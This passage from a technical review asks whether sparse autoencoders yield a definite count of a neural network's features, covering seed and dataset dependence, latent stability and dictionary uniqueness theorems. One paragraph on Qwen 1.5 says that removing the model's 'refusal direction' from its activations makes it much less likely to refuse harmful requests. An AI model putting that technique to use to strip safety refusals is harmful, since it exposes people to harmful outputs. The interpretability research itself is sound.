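Peng and colleagues, who think networks have a unique set of atomic features, reply that manifolds are compatible with their theory because ordinary one-dimensional features can form a curve if their strengths are correlated.

To show this, they fed the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" into gemini-embedding-2, a Google embedding model. From an SAE with 131,072 latents, they picked twelve related to months. They used only the strengths of these twelve latents for each date and ignored their directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, showed a circular structure in these strengths like the one in the original embeddings.

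The circle must come from dates that activate the latents for neighboring months, such as January and February. If each date activated only the latent for its own month, and did so equally strongly, all twelve months would be the same distance apart, and January would be no closer to February than to July.

Peng and colleagues found a similar result for colours. They started with 765 colours written as hex codes, the six-character codes used on web pages, and kept 374 that were fairly bright and saturated. Eight latents were enough to reproduce the main structure. The same latents responded to colour words in several languages and to paintings, which suggests that they represent colours and not just patterns of characters.

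These are demonstrations more than tests, because the researchers chose the latents and filtered the colours after exploring the data. The results also fit the rival account, since tiling a circle would produce latents like these twelve, each responding to one part of the year with some overlap.

The extra windings in the InceptionV1 block don't settle whether it contains many separate features or a single continuous one either. If detectors are evenly spaced around a ring and their responses all have the same shape, the main patterns of variation in their strengths are waves that go round the ring once, twice, three times and so on. A ring of separate, overlapping features would therefore look much like a single bent circle.

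Larger dictionaries could help distinguish the two accounts. If the months are atomic features, a much larger SAE with a suitable L0 should still have twelve latents for the months, perhaps along with latents for particular dates. If the latents are tiles, the twelve could be replaced by more latents that each cover a shorter stretch of the year. The published demonstration uses only one dictionary size, so we can't tell from it which happens.

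### Does counting manifolds give a definite number?

If we count manifolds, the first circle is one feature whatever error we allow. But we still need a rule for where one manifold ends and another begins. Suppose a network represents the day of the week as one circle and the time of year as another, in perpendicular planes, and adds the two together. The possible sums form the surface of a doughnut in four dimensions. We could describe this surface exactly as two features with two dimensions each, or as one feature with four.

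It seems natural to count two features, because the day of the week and the time of year vary independently. But many quantities, such as temperature and time of year, are partly correlated, so the researcher would have to decide how correlated two quantities must be to count as one feature.

Training doesn't automatically settle this, because a limit on active blocks favours packing several features into one block, much as a sparsity penalty favours a single latent for "blue square". *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested the method on artificial data with 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved, and found as many as three straight features sharing one block.

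They also saw the opposite problem, in which one curved feature was split between two blocks. Which features were split depended on the random seed, and every feature had a block to itself in at least one of ten runs. Splitting occurred even with exactly 128 blocks for the 128 features. The blocks still recovered the features much better than an ordinary SAE did, with an average *R*² of 0.77 compared with 0.36. Making overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

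Blocks correspond less closely to single features in real image models. Jerpelea and Ananthram had to disable several blocks at once to remove most features. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) shows learned blocks that respond to unrelated parts of images, and proposes using labelled objects during training to keep each concept together. That may produce more meaningful blocks, but what counts as one feature would then depend partly on the labels.

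The best evidence that manifolds could be more definite than latents comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who compared SAEs of different designs. The decoder directions matched poorly, but the patterns of activity matched closely for inputs from one known manifold, such as the days of the week. The SAEs divided the circle differently, but they all preserved it. However, the researchers had chosen these manifolds in advance. The comparison shows that different SAEs agree on the shape of a manifold that researchers have already identified, but counting manifolds would require the SAEs to agree on the full list of them.

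## Does the count change with the training data and the random seed?

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same layer of the same network, can learn quite different latents if they are trained on different texts or start from different random weights. Neither difference changes the network, so a count that varies with either can't be purely a fact about the network.

### How rare can a concept be?

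Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept has to be before it gets its own latent. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). To look for each concept's latent, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt naming the concept and had Claude describe the five latents most active on the last token. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept. They compared the results with how often each concept's name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

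Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. In each of the three SAEs, the chance of having one reached 50% at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of alive latents}}$$

In the largest SAE, which had about 12 million alive latents, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent if its name appeared about once in 12 million tokens, or slightly less often. If this pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens will need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents to have the same chance.

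Templeton and colleagues speculated that this is connected to Zipf's law, by which the *n*th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/*n*. Suppose the *n*th most common concept has frequency *C*/*n*, and the SAE gives one latent to each of the *N* most common concepts. The rarest concept with a latent then has frequency *C*/*N*, which matches the measured cut-off if *C* is slightly below 1. This cut-off doesn't depend on *M*, the number of features in the model, as long as *M* is larger than *N*.

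The 40% of London boroughs that had no latent in the largest dictionary may fall below the cut-off because they appear too rarely in the SAE's training text. Olah's coffee-shop argument, published by Anthropic, concerns much rarer concepts. It implies that there are at least 1.3 billion features and that an SAE with 13 million would have found at most 1% of them.

Finding that many features would take a great deal of compute. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE must be trained on a fixed number of examples of each concept, its training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute is proportional to the dictionary size multiplied by the amount of data, so finding a hundred times as many features would take about 10,000 times as much compute. Olah thought that features below some frequency might be effectively impossible to find without far more efficient methods.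 But a model can contain information about a coffee shop or a borough without having a separate feature for it.

A concept's frequency could matter at two stages. Claude may never have formed a feature for a concept that was rare in its training data, or the SAE may have missed the feature because the concept was rare in the SAE's data. Templeton and colleagues couldn't distinguish these possibilities because the two datasets were very similar.

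If the SAE's data is what matters, the number of features found is roughly the number of concepts whose frequency is above a cut-off in the text the researcher chose. Suppose 1% of a general corpus is about medicine, and one disease appears once in 100 million tokens, always in medical text. By the rule, an SAE trained on the whole corpus needs about 100 million alive latents for an even chance of including the disease. An SAE trained only on the medical text needs about a million for the same chance, because the disease appears there once in a million tokens.

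### The same network with different text

The 2024 post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compared two SAEs trained on the middle layer of the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 latents and used 400 million tokens of data, and only the text differed. One SAE was trained on the Pile, a large general collection of text, and the other on conversations with chatbots.

They compared how well each SAE represented the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activation vectors for harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction from the activation vectors makes the model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct the direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did. That single latent fired mostly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The most similar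 latent in the Pile SAE seemed to respond to harmful subjects in general.

Someone using the chat SAE might therefore count refusal as one feature, while someone using the Pile SAE might not count it at all. This difference is hard to predict from the usual quality measures. Each SAE explained about 81% of the variance on its own kind of text and about 75% on the other's.

The researchers also trained SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen from before its chat training. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. For this direction, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. But the experiment covers only one small model and one direction, and with one SAE per combination of model and dataset, chance differences between training runs could have contributed.

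*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) treats this dependence as a reason to abandon general-purpose SAEs. It argues that an SAE trained on broad text uses most of its limited latents on the most common patterns. SAEs trained only on medical text had more specific latents, and these were easier to interpret than the medical latents in a set of general-purpose SAEs. Because the medical SAEs left little structured variance unexplained, the paper concludes that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features needed for a single field.

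A low error doesn't show that each concept has its own latent, so it doesn't show that a complete count is possible, even one field at a time. A narrow corpus also creates the opposite risk. When there are fewer concepts to cover, a sparsity penalty can cause spare latents to represent combinations of concepts, as in the "blue square" example. The count for medicine would then still depend on the dictionary size.

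### A network that has learned nothing

Because the text has so much influence, some latents may describe the text more than the network. One way to check is to train an SAE on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing from any text.

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights within each matrix of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the tokens alone could supply.

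Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the check on language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents, then tried to tell real examples of each latent firing from false ones using its description. In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

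These results are compatible with the earlier ones because Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had studied an even smaller one. In random networks, latents at every depth mostly fired on one token or a few, while in trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. The scores did not capture this difference.

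Heap and colleagues suggest that language may already have a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. They also consider that random networks might add sparse structure themselves, but do not determine the cause. Either way, counting every latent with a good description would give a long list of features even for an untrained network.

We could accept that a random network represents which token it is reading. To exclude such cases, we need to know how the network uses the information. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE is trained without information about how later parts of the network use the activation vectors. If a latent for Arabic script also makes Arabic tokens more likely in the output, the SAE's training can't have produced that match by itself.

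### The same text with different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting weights differed.

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so the researchers had to pair up latents across SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

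Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose called the unshared latents "orphans", and many were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which passages activated the latent. The latent matched to it in the other SAE fired on single characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10.

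Smaller dictionaries have a larger share of latents that match across seeds. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), SAEs with just 15 latents, trained on whole sentences, had an average match rate of 93% across five seeds. For Google's embedding model, Peng and colleagues found matches for 92% of latents in a dictionary of 512, 87% in one of 4,096 and 54% in one of 32,768. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend in their own SAEs and took it as a sign that SAEs diverge with scale. But in Peng and colleagues' experiment, the larger dictionaries had more matched latents as well as more unmatched ones. The number of matched latents rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856.

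Retraining the network as well as the SAE is a harder test. Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs from two one-layer models trained with different seeds. The median correlation between a latent's activity and that of its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. They noted that a poor match could mean either that the SAEs had split the same features differently or that the two networks had learned different features.

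### Which latents come back?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used many more seeds, so they could study individual latents. They trained 96 SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). They called the latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match, and unstable if at most 5% did.

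About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones on average, and their descriptions were mostly about spelling, such as words starting with "Tro" or containing "cran". The descriptions of stable latents were more often about phrases, grammar or meaning. Switching off unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents.

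Stability also distinguished trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had accurate descriptions. A latent's recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence of learned structure than an accurate description.

This suggests counting only the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues report the stable share for several models and dictionary sizes, and multiplying the two gives the number of stable latents:

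| Dictionary size | GPT-2, layer 7 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Pythia 160M, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 7,300 | 9,200 | 8,400 |
| 32,768 | 14,400 | 18,000 | 18,600 |
| 65,536 | 28,300 | 31,600 | 20,700 |

For GPT-2, the number of stable latents almost doubles whenever the dictionary does, so this count also depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. The Pythia layer is an exception. At the last increase in dictionary size, its stable latents increased by only 11%, while the unstable share rose from 10% to 47%. The layer may have been running out of features that every SAE can find. However, the two other Pythia layers in the study showed no such slowdown, with increases of 73% and 127%.

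Changing the type of SAE also has a large effect. The table below compares SAEs with 16,384 latents for the same layer of GPT-2. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the most active latents, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a firing threshold for each latent.

| Type of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
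| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAEs agree most across seeds but explain the least variance. Agreement also doesn't mean that the latents are correct. An L1 penalty favours nine latents over six for the coloured shapes, and SAEs trained with different seeds could all learn the same nine. Among the TopK SAEs, those with the lowest L0 agree most, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 makes latents mix several features. SAEs trained with different seeds may learn the same mixtures.

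Longer training reduces the unstable share only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs can perform well on the usual quality measures without huge amounts of data, but that more data makes them recover reproducible latents more reliably. An SAE can therefore score well on those measures while its latents are still changing.

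The effect of the seed may be related to the choice of text. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes training without any outside dataset. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, it uses text that the model generates, and this improved agreement between seeds. This removes one arbitrary choice, although the generated text would still depend on how researchers prompt and sample from the model.

### A shared space with different directions

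Gerasimov and colleagues found that the decoder directions of unstable latents concentrate in fewer dimensions than those of stable latents, and that they occupy a similar region from one SAE to another. In GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions, the unstable directions effectively used about 450 to 500 dimensions and the stable ones about 620. The SAEs may therefore use different sets of directions to represent the same part of the activation space.

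To show how this could happen, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 generic directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the real features poorly, although the SAEs recovered much of the plane.

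The correct number of features in this example is 100, but the SAEs can't identify all of them individually. The result shows that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show real unstable latents arise this way.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents in crowded parts of the activation space are unstable. They expected this because each SAE would have more freedom to choose among similar directions there. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, with three seeds per setting, and measured each latent's crowding as its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

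Crowded latents came back more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Given one stable and one unstable latent, choosing by crowding alone would identify the stable one about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for choosing by firing frequency.

A latent in a crowded region can match one in another SAE by accident, because many directions there are similar. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing the latents' activations. A stable latent and its best match in another SAE fired on nearly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. SAEs trained with different seeds had therefore learned the same latent, not just a similar one.

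This is also evidence that most crowded latents aren't arbitrary tiles of a continuous shape. If each seed could place its tiles differently, a tile and its nearest match would often share only some of their tokens. But the test covered only latents that recurred, so the unstable ones may still come from a shared subspace.

Stability again depended heavily on how many latents were allowed to be active. At an L0 of 64, 64% of the latents were stable. This fell to 56% at an L0 of 128 and 3% at 256. Most latents were dead at 256, but even among those that fired, only about 16% were stable. All of these agreement rates may be somewhat too high. Lim and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose all gave every SAE the same data in the same order, which probably makes the latents easier to match.

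### What the disagreement could mean for a total

One explanation is that the network has a single large set of features and each SAE finds only part of it. Interpretable orphans fit this explanation well, and so does the frequency cut-off, because a concept close to the cut-off might get a latent in one run but not in the next. The total number of features would then be larger than any one dictionary, and researchers could try to estimate it from the overlap between runs, much as ecologists estimate how many species they haven't seen.

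Another possibility is that many decompositions are about equally good. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the shape of the SAE's loss function, which has many low points that training can settle into. Adding up the latents from different runs would then count the same information several times. In the coloured shapes example, this would be like adding the six latents of one code to the nine of the other and reporting fifteen features. The number of dimensions that the unstable latents occupy might be stable, without there being a definite number of features in those dimensions.

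Orphans could also be noise, in which case we should discard them and the total would be smaller than the dictionary. Their weak effect on the model's predictions and the high instability in random networks both support this. But noise wouldn't explain why many orphans have clear descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues also built an SAE from latents that had recurred across runs and trained it briefly. Some of its latents then moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

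Each of these explanations can be true of some latents. The spelling latents in GPT-2 look more like alternative ways of dividing a shared space, and the Supreme Court latent looks more like a real feature that the other run missed.

### Does pooling the seeds level off?

If every SAE draws from one finite set, combining the latents from more and more seeds should eventually stop producing new ones. We can work out how the pool grows from the published match rates. Let $u_k$ be the share of latents in one SAE that have no match in any of $k-1$ others. The *k*th SAE then adds about $u_k F$ new latents, where *F* is the dictionary size, so after *K* seeds the pool holds roughly

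$$F\,(1 + u_2 + u_3 + \dots + u_K)$$

In Paulo and Belrose's experiment on Pythia, 58% of the second SAE's latents were new ($u_2$), and about 35% of the ninth's were still new ($u_9$). The shares for the SAEs in between must lie between these two values, so the nine SAEs together contain roughly 132,000 to 177,000 distinct latents, at least four times as many as one SAE. The ninth SAE alone added more than 11,000.

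The pool can level off only if $u_k$ falls to zero fast enough. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve that flattens out above zero fits the shares much better than one that keeps falling towards zero. If the first curve is right, every new seed adds at least a fixed number of latents and the pool grows without limit. Even a power law drawn through 58% and 35% falls only as $k^{-1/3}$, so the pool would grow as $k^{2/3}$ and never level off. However, these are extrapolations, and nine seeds are too few to tell what would happen after a thousand.

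The result was different for the 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, so a second SAE adds about 4,100 latents to the first 16,384. The 96th can add at most about 1,600, because only unstable latents can still be new by then. For the ReLU SAEs with an L0 of 62, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 50. The list of features for the same layer of the same network could therefore seem nearly complete or open-ended, depending on the type of SAE.

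Even a pool that had stopped growing could give the wrong number, because pooling needs a rule for removing duplicates. Gerasimov and colleagues drop any latent whose cosine similarity to one already in the pool is 0.7 or more, meaning the angle between them is about 46° or less. At most seven directions in a plane can all be further apart than that. Their artificial data had 20 features in a plane, so the pool for that plane would level off at seven or fewer latents however many seeds they used. In a region with hundreds of dimensions, the same rule allows an enormous number of directions, so the pool could keep growing long after passing the true number.

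## Under what conditions is there one true number?

Researchers who pool latents from many SAEs look for a true number without assuming that one exists. Another approach is to assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, and to work out whether a different list could produce the same vectors. If no other list can, the number of features is the length of that list.

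### When the size is known in advance

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved an early theorem of this kind in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (2006). Hillar and Sommer (2011) reached the same conclusion with weaker assumptions in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*. They start from a list of *M* directions, at most *K* of which are active at once. If another list of *M* directions rebuilds all the same vectors, also with at most *K* active at once, the theorem implies that the two lists are identical except for the order and lengths of the directions.

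This holds if no two combinations of up to *K* features produce the same vector, and if the data include enough vectors from every possible set of *K* features.

The case of one active feature shows why the result is plausible. Every vector then lies along one of *M* lines. An alternative list that uses only one direction at a time must include a direction along each line, so if it has *M* directions, it has exactly one along each line and no others.

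For larger *K*, the theorem needs a lot of data. Drawing $K+1$ random vectors from each set of *K* features is enough. With six features, two of them active, there are 15 sets, so 45 vectors are enough. With 1,000 features and five active, there are about 8 trillion sets, which would take about 50 trillion vectors. These numbers are sufficient, but fewer vectors might also work.

We can't use these theorems to determine how many features a network has, because they take the number as given. They also don't cover an alternative list with more directions and fewer of them active, such as the nine-latent code for coloured shapes.

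### Letting the size and sparsity vary

Peng and colleagues removed both restrictions. In their theory, a dictionary of size *m* and description length *k* consists of *m* directions of length 1 and a rule that gives each direction a strength on every input. The strengths can't be negative, and at most *k* of them are above zero on any input. The directions, written as the columns of a matrix *B*, must also satisfy

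$$\lVert Bv \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for every list of numbers *v* with at most 2*k* non-zero entries, where $\gamma$ is a fixed constant between 0 and 1. This prevents small groups of directions from cancelling out. If two sets of strengths gave the same activation vector, their difference would have at most 2*k* non-zero entries and *B* would turn it into zero, which the inequality forbids. Each activation vector therefore has only one description in a given dictionary.

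The inequality also excludes some dictionaries that an SAE could learn. A dictionary with latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square" violates it if two or more latents can be active at once, because blue plus square minus $\sqrt{2}$ times "blue square" is zero. The theorem leaves such mixtures of parts and combinations out of the comparison, so it doesn't rule them out.

The theory assumes that an atomic dictionary of size *M* and description length *K* reconstructs every activation vector exactly, which is a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. It does not require what Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility, since the strengths only have to be recoverable by some method, however complicated.

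Another exact dictionary is efficient if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- it has the same size and description length as the atomic dictionary ($m = M$ and $k = K$)
- it has a smaller description length ($k < K$), whatever its size
- it is smaller and has less than twice the description length ($m < M$ and $k < 2K$)

The theorem also requires the features to be rich. For any *K* atomic features, their strengths on the inputs where no other feature is active must not fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. For two features, this means that the ratio of their strengths takes infinitely many values.

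If the features are rich, the atomic dictionary is the only efficient one, apart from the order of its directions. No exact dictionary has a smaller description length. Any smaller exact dictionary must use at least 2*K* latents on some input, twice the atomic dictionary's maximum. Peng and colleagues proved the final version of this result with help from AI and verified it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

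A network can therefore have at most one rich dictionary. If it had two, the one with the smaller description length would be efficient relative to the other. If their description lengths were equal, the smaller dictionary would be efficient relative to the other, and if their sizes were also equal, either would be. In each case, by the theorem, the two would be identical. Under these conditions, *M* is the true number of features.

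Peng and colleagues also give a new proof of a related result for nearly all possible choices of atomic directions. In a space of *d* dimensions, an exact dictionary with *m* latents, where *m* is larger than *d*, must have a description length of at least

$$1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-m}{M}$$

For vectors of 3,072 numbers, a dictionary 10% smaller than the atomic one would need more than 300 active latents on some input.

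### Why a smaller dictionary needs twice as many latents

The proof pairs each atomic feature with a different latent in the rival dictionary, which is possible only if there are enough latents. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Pick any *K* atomic features. The rival rebuilds every input that uses only these features, each time with at most *k* latents. It has a finite number of sets of *k* latents, and because the features are rich, the inputs don't fit into finitely many lower-dimensional slices. One set of *k* latents must therefore be able to rebuild every combination of the *K* features. This requires *k* to be at least *K*.
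2. Suppose now that *k* is less than 2*K*. Link each atomic feature to the latents that rebuild its direction. By step 1, any *K* features link to at most $2K-1$ latents between them.
3. Any group of up to 2*K* features links to at least as many latents as it has features, because their directions are independent.
4. By Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about pairing, every feature can have its own latent if this is true of groups of every size.
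5. Suppose that some larger group had too few latents, and take the smallest such group. It is then possible to connect $2K+1$ of its features in a branching tree, using a different shared latent for each of the 2*K* connections. Colour the features in the tree alternately red and green. One colour has at most *K* features, but every connection has a feature of that colour at one end, so those features link to at least 2*K* latents. This contradicts step 2.
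6. Every atomic feature therefore has its own latent, and the rival has at least *M* latents.

Step 5 is new, and it is the reason the theorem has a factor of two. When the two dictionaries have the same size and description length, a simpler argument shows that they are identical. Each set of *K* features spans the same space as some set of *K* latents, and comparing two sets that share only one feature isolates that feature's direction.

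### Colours and shapes again

For the coloured shapes, whether the theorem applies depends on the strengths. Suppose first that every colour and shape is either fully present or absent. Blue and square then always have the same strength when they occur together, so the six-latent code is not rich. The theorem therefore does not rule out other exact codes, and the nine-latent code is one.

But the nine-latent code is itself rich, because with one latent active at a time, the condition requires only that each latent is active on some input. We can therefore treat the nine combinations as the atomic features, and by the theorem, they are the only efficient dictionary. The six-latent code doesn't count as efficient because it uses exactly twice as many latents per input. For this network, the true number in the theorem's sense is nine, although we built the network from six directions.

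If the two strengths vary independently, an input can be strongly blue and only slightly square. A "blue square" latent can rebuild only one ratio of blue to square, so nine latents with one active can no longer rebuild every input exactly. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nine-latent code loses 12.5% of the squared length of the activation vectors on average. Someone who accepted an error of 15% could still count nine features.

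Even with varying strengths, the theorem as stated doesn't apply to the six-latent code. The theorem requires every pair of features to occur together, but blue never occurs with red, and only nine of the 15 pairs occur at all.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives a weaker condition that applies here. For each feature, the combinations containing it must have nothing else in common, and every feature must appear in the same number of combinations. Both requirements are met in this case. For example, blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles share only blue, and each feature appears in three combinations. The six-latent code is therefore the only exact one with six latents and at most two active.

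The theorem doesn't cover this case, but we can rule out the remaining alternatives without it. The activation vectors span six dimensions, so an exact dictionary needs at least six latents, and one active latent can't represent all the ratios. Six is therefore the true number when the strengths vary.

### Do real concepts vary enough?

No language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length can literally meet the richness condition, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. A dictionary with one latent for every input would then be exact with one latent active, provided no two inputs pointed in nearly the same direction. The condition is better understood as an idealisation of very many varied inputs. The counting argument in Hillar and Sommer supports this reading, because a large enough finite sample rules out every rival dictionary of a given size.

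Many combinations of concepts are also impossible or extremely unlikely. Some concepts exclude each other, as colours do in the example, and some imply others, since a text about dogs is always about animals. The condition also requires inputs on which only a chosen set of features is active, but it is hard to write a text about five arbitrary topics that has no other properties, such as a language or a style.

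Features that always occur together cause a more basic problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate two such features without further assumptions. It concludes that an SAE should not be understood as revealing "the" unique feature basis. Peng and colleagues make a similar point, and their result on trained dictionaries has to exclude such features.

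It is unclear how often strengths vary independently. A text can be about tennis to different degrees, but whether it mentions Nadal seems to be a yes-or-no matter. In the SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained, latents fire at different strengths. One for the word "transform" had a strength of 0.28 on the word alone and 0.04 on a question about Wick rotation, a technique in physics. But the theory requires the strengths of *K* features to vary independently, which is harder to establish than variation in one latent.

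### What a dictionary that is too small recovers

Uniqueness would have little practical use if an SAE needed all *M* latents to find any atomic features. Peng and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, the recovery principle, about dictionaries that are too small and only approximately exact. It implies that a larger dictionary recovers more atomic features, starting with the most common in the training data.

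The conditions are more realistic in that not every combination of features has to occur. For any two features, each only has to appear without the other reasonably often, so mutually exclusive features are allowed. The strengths must still vary smoothly within each combination that occurs. The dictionary must also use the correct description length *K*, and its error must be within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. An SAE encoder may not achieve that error, since it can compute each latent using only a dot product and a threshold.

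Number the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature *i* is active. A dictionary of size *m* then recovers feature *i* if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

The tail $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of the features that don't fit into the dictionary, and *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m* or *M*. A recovered feature has a latent that points in nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs.

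This guarantee is weak. If frequency falls as rank to the power −1.5, the tail is proportional to $m^{-1/2}$, and the condition holds for ranks up to roughly $m^{1/3}$. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, that is about 50 features before taking *C* into account. A dictionary a thousand times larger would guarantee only ten times as many. If frequency falls as rank to the power −1 or more slowly, there is no comparable guarantee.

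Taking *C* into account makes the guarantee far weaker. With eight active features and $\gamma = 0.5$, the formulas in the proof make *C* larger than $10^{200}$. The theorem then guarantees nothing for a dictionary smaller than *M*, unless the missing features are almost never active. The result holds in principle, and Peng and colleagues don't consider the bound tight.

They got much better results in simulations with 4,096 known features, eight of them active on each input. They trained SAEs of several sizes and checked how many latents in each had a counterpart in every larger SAE. With feature frequencies based on a power of −1.6 and the correct number of active latents, at least 93% of the latents at each size had a counterpart that fired in nearly the same way. Allowing far too few active latents lowered this share considerably. The simulated data met the theory's assumptions by design,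 so the result shows that training can work when those assumptions are true.

### Why general features might vanish and return

The recovery principle doesn't cover hierarchies, because a feature for dogs never appears without one for pets. A third theorem covers simple hierarchies in which each parent feature has two children and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A large enough dictionary has a separate latent for the parent and for each child, each firing in nearly the same pattern as its feature, again starting with the most common families.

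The theorem fixes when the latents fire, but not their directions. If the pet and dog features both have a strength of 1, the activation vector is

$$a_{pet} + a_{dog} = 1.5\,a_{pet} + (a_{dog} - 0.5\,a_{pet})$$

A dictionary could therefore use a latent for "dog minus half of pet", as long as the pet latent fired more strongly on dogs. The number of features and the inputs that activate each one would stay the same. But if the original directions are perpendicular, the new dog latent has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the old one. If we subtracted twice the pet direction instead, the similarity would be 0.45, and a researcher who compared directions would not recognise the two latents as the same feature.

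Peng and colleagues use the hierarchy to explain feature splitting. They call a latent a molecule if it mixes several atomic directions. In their account, small SAEs learn molecules because they don't have room for all the atoms, and larger SAEs break the molecules up. The table gives numbers for the pets example, with every strength equal to 1 and the directions perpendicular.

| Latents available | What they represent | Active per animal | Squared error |
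|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a mixture of pet, dog and cat | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | pet with dog, pet with cat | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | pet, dog, cat | 2 | 0 |

Only the middle row lacks a latent for all pets, which is why Peng and colleagues expect lost general latents to return.

However, the third step doesn't follow from the table. Two latents already give an exact reconstruction, and using all three doubles the number of active latents without reducing the error. The pet latent should return only if the SAE is allowed enough active latents and the strengths of "pet" and "dog" vary separately, so that a fixed mixture of the two is no longer exact. The hierarchical theorem assumes both conditions.

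Peng and colleagues illustrate molecules with a latent from an SAE of size 4,096 that fired on several unrelated uses of "transform". They rebuilt its direction from latents in their largest SAE, treating those as stand-ins for atoms. The main components were latents for the word itself, the Transformers films and toys, the idea of change, electrical transformers and sequences of geometric transformations. The rebuilt direction combined 17 latents and had a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the original.

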